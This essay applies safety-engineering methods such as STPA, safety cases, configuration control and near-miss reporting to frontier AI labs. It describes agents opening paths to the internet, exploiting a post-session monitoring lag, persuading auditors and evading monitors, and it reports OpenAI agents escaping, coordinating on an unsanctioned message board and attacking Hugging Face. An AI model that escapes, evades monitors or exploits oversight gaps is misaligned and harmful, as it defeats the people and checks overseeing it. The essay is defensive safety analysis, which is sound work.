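NASA's authority to call a halt applied mostly to launches, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as sales, through a defined process that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is so weak. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for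 AI research.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. They found a named authority that could allow internal use of a model before a full audit was complete, but no one named as able to pause or restrict it. Companies may have given someone that power without saying so.

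A limit can also weaken if the labs raise it each time a model comes close, as NASA's reviewers did with the limit on acceptable O-ring damage. One defense is to make stopping routine. NASA builds planned holds into its countdowns so teams can catch up without anyone having to admit a problem. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research could work the same way, and Lifland values it partly as practice.

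### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents happen when people and machines fail to keep a system within safe limits, even if no part breaks. An AI company could have such an accident if it let a coding agent change the live software that keeps its test machines off the internet.

In step one, the analysts list the unacceptable losses, which here include harm to outsiders and the company's loss of control over its own code. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a test machine that can reach the internet while running a model. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that no test machine may reach the internet during a test.

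In step two, they draw a diagram of who controls what. The agent changes the network rules, an engineer sets its tasks and approves its changes, and a safety team can shut it down. Logs, test results and alerts carry information back to the engineer and the safety team. The diagram also records what each person believes about the system, because someone with a wrong belief can give a dangerous command that seems reasonable to them.

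In step three, the analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities.

| How a command can be unsafe | The agent releases a change | The safety team stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | An urgent repair to the network rules never goes live | The agent keeps removing network blocks |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The change opens a path to the internet | The agent has deleted an old rule and not yet written the new one |
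| It comes at the wrong time | The change goes live before anyone reviews it | The change is already live |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A temporary exception stays open after the test that needed it | The agent restarts before anyone finds the cause |

In step four, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the command to stop an agent could come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reads an agent's work after a session ends, and Carlucci and colleagues found a further lag of about 30 minutes before a person looks at a flagged case. If the agent opens a path to the internet at 2:00 and works until 6:00, a person sees the alert at 6:30. If getting permission to stop the agent takes until 7:00, the test machine has been online for five hours, even though everyone followed the procedure. The analysts could then require a person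 to review every change to the network rules before it goes live, and let whoever is on duty stop the agent without asking.

Researchers have applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to frontier AI only a few times. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and that system safety methods have rarely been used on such models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a company's internal research agent, for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case, and found causes of failure that the sketch had not covered. For example, security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down if research managers objected, and the agent might persuade a human auditor to trust it.

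STPA need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot was about keeping a service running, not about AI.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent. One of the related methods looks for ways that safeguards weaken in ordinary use, and they described several that testing the model by itself would not reveal. Permission exceptions pile up, staff remove alarms that never catch anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agent writes more code. The model can change overnight while the alarms remain tuned to the old one. Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and tend to confirm it. Over months, the agent's own code and tests become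 the standard by which people judge its next change.

The analysis came from public documents, so it describes how companies say they work. Other analysts would have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. The method for spotting gradual weakening assumes that everyone is doing their best, an assumption that would fail for an agent trying to get around its monitors. To use these methods on frontier AI, analysts would have to treat the agent as a possible opponent and repeat the analysis whenever the company installs a new model.

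The results are more useful when engineers can turn them into rules that software enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves a meeting because its user has a medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues the reason. Every tool works correctly, but the agent still discloses private information. The paper's analysis leads to a rule that private details of an event may not go to people who aren't attending it, and a program outside the language model checks each email before it goes out. A mathematical search found no violations once such rules were in place, though it covered only a limited number of steps in a simplified model of the system. Doshi and colleagues prefer such rules to asking the user to approve every action, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

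STPA could also become a ritual. Carlucci and colleagues used an AI model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a safety team could easily file such a list without acting on it. Kroll and colleagues ask whether the method can work at all for systems that people specify through examples, and warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the easier it is to mistake passing it for being safe. Nobody has yet shown that a lab using STPA has fewer accidents.

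### Safety cases and configuration control

NASA has been moving from prescribed requirements toward evidence-based safety cases. *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety argument that grows as a space project proceeds. Reviewers examine the argument at the end of each phase, and the project moves on only if it is strong enough. NASA's reason is that no one can check directly whether a mission is safe, the way they can check a bolt's diameter. The agency and its supplier therefore agree on what would count as enough evidence, and the supplier has more freedom in how to provide it.

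A safety case suits learned systems better than a long list of requirements does. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging its work was very low, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic has since published similar reports on newer models. The argument is only as good as the list of dangers it is based on, and Mylius thinks that no safety case can give high assurance without a systematic search for hazards.

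The evidence in a safety case is about one model with a particular set of instructions and monitors. Engineers therefore need configuration control over everything that shapes the model's behavior, including its training data, weights, permissions and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question).

In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, without authorization, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review, and began publishing its prompts. In July Grok praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to code outside the model, which had been live for 16 hours and had added unwanted instructions. Tighter control of the prompt file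 did not prevent a change elsewhere in the code from affecting the model's instructions.

Safety tools that use AI need the same control. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model performs STPA. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, documents credited to different model versions, and rules that change between runs. A good record would let an auditor trace each conclusion to the exact weights, prompt and rules behind it. Engineers can identify the weights with a hash, a short string computed from the file. If any number in the file changes, so does the hash.

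A hash shows that something changed but not what the change will do. For a learned system, engineers would have to link each claim in the safety case to the components it depends on, and rerun the tests behind the claim when any of those components changes. Changing a prompt might require an afternoon of automated tests, while new weights could invalidate most of the safety case.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left about 40 percent of the hazards open. AI companies could make the same mistake if they write a safety case for a model they have already decided to release.

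### Reporting mishaps and near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove the names, publish the reports and warn the industry about dangers. The FAA usually waives penalties for people who report an accidental violation within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

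Governments have recently begun to require AI developers to report incidents. A California law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| | NASA's aviation reporting system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Mainly AI developers |
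| What they report | Mostly events in which nobody was hurt | "Critical" incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic risk |
| Why they report | Protection from most FAA penalties | Fines for failing to report |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which can't punish anyone | The state's emergency services office |
| What others learn | Individual reports without names, and warnings | A yearly anonymous summary |

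California's law is closer to accident reporting than to learning from close calls. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury.

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows what a near-miss system might catch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that OpenAI missed several chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. Nobody can be sure that acting on that sighting would have prevented the attack, but the sighting resembles the United crew's escape.

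The outside investigation was small by aviation or space standards. It had three investigators, two from METR and one contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The Columbia board had 13 members and a staff of about 120, and took almost seven months. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which is more than most companies have done, but a developer could refuse next time.

Near-miss reporting would need to work differently for AI. Pilots report their own mistakes, but most evidence of an AI model's mistakes is in its logs, so companies would have to search for near misses as well as rely on staff reports. They would also need a definition of a near miss that doesn't depend on a complete specification. One option is to count every case in which a model got past a safeguard and only another safeguard, or luck, prevented harm. Reports of a new way to escape a test could help attackers,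 so full reports might go only to other labs and government testers.

NASA's role also suggests that a mission agency could collect safety reports about models without building or regulating them. NASA collected reports well because it knew aviation and had no power over pilots. But collecting reports isn't enough. NASA's own engineers recorded foam strikes for years before one destroyed the space shuttle Columbia.

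### Can good habits prevent accidents?

Amodei has written that "with the right choices" companies can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz calls this an operational excellence theory in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that careless companies can make things much worse, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. Safety researchers had a similar argument about reactors and aircraft carriers.

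The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Operators who thought the reactor had too much water cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that one fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can add to the complexity. Perrow thought society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

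A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. They found that people there trained constantly, checked one another, and let whoever knew most make the decision, whatever their rank. In a well-known story from the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found it, and commended the sailor the next day.

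In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, some caused by safety measures, and organizations that hid their mistakes. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained more. But no American weapon has ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield, which the Berkeley researchers could fairly claim as a success.

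Frontier AI looks closer to Perrow's dangerous category. Nobody can trace how a model's weights will interact with its tools, and agents can work faster than people can check them. AI labs also lack much of what helped aircraft carriers, whose crews repeated the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changed slowly. A lab that installs a new model every few months has much less chance to practice.

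But companies can choose how tightly to couple an AI system, even if they can't make the model simpler. Carlucci and colleagues propose software that slows an agent down or holds back its work whenever it gets ahead of its reviewers. Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod" for the same purpose. These measures make a company slower than its rivals, so they are the most likely to weaken under competition. Perrow's theory is therefore a stronger argument for rules that bind every company than against the engineering habits.

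### Measuring whether the habits work

It will take a long time to learn from counts of serious accidents whether these habits work. Suppose a company had four serious accidents in the year before it adopted them and two in the year after. If the risk hadn't changed, each of the six accidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and two or fewer would have fallen in the second year about one time in three (22 of 64 possible arrangements). A drop from 20 accidents to 10 would happen by chance only about one time in 20, but that comparison requires 30 serious AI accidents, and nobody should wait for that many.

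Public lists of incidents don't solve this. Mylius leads the AI Incident Tracker, which sorts reported incidents into categories, according to MIT FutureTech's profile *Simon Mylius*. But the number of reports can rise because AI is getting more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

A company could get a better answer by first introducing the habits to a random half of its teams. Auditors would then take same-size samples of agent logs from each half and count how often an agent got past a safeguard per thousand hours of work. They should not rely on the number of staff reports, because it ought to rise at first if people feel safer reporting. The company could also plant harmless flaws in its agents' code and measure how many the reviewers caught and how quickly.

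Carlucci and colleagues suggest other figures for detecting when a habit is turning into a ritual, including the share of agent activity that anyone monitors, the time between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Companies could publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, since an attacker could use them. If the teams that adopted the habits let through as many planted flaws as the other teams, and their agents got past safeguards just as often, the habits would be adding paperwork without improving safety.
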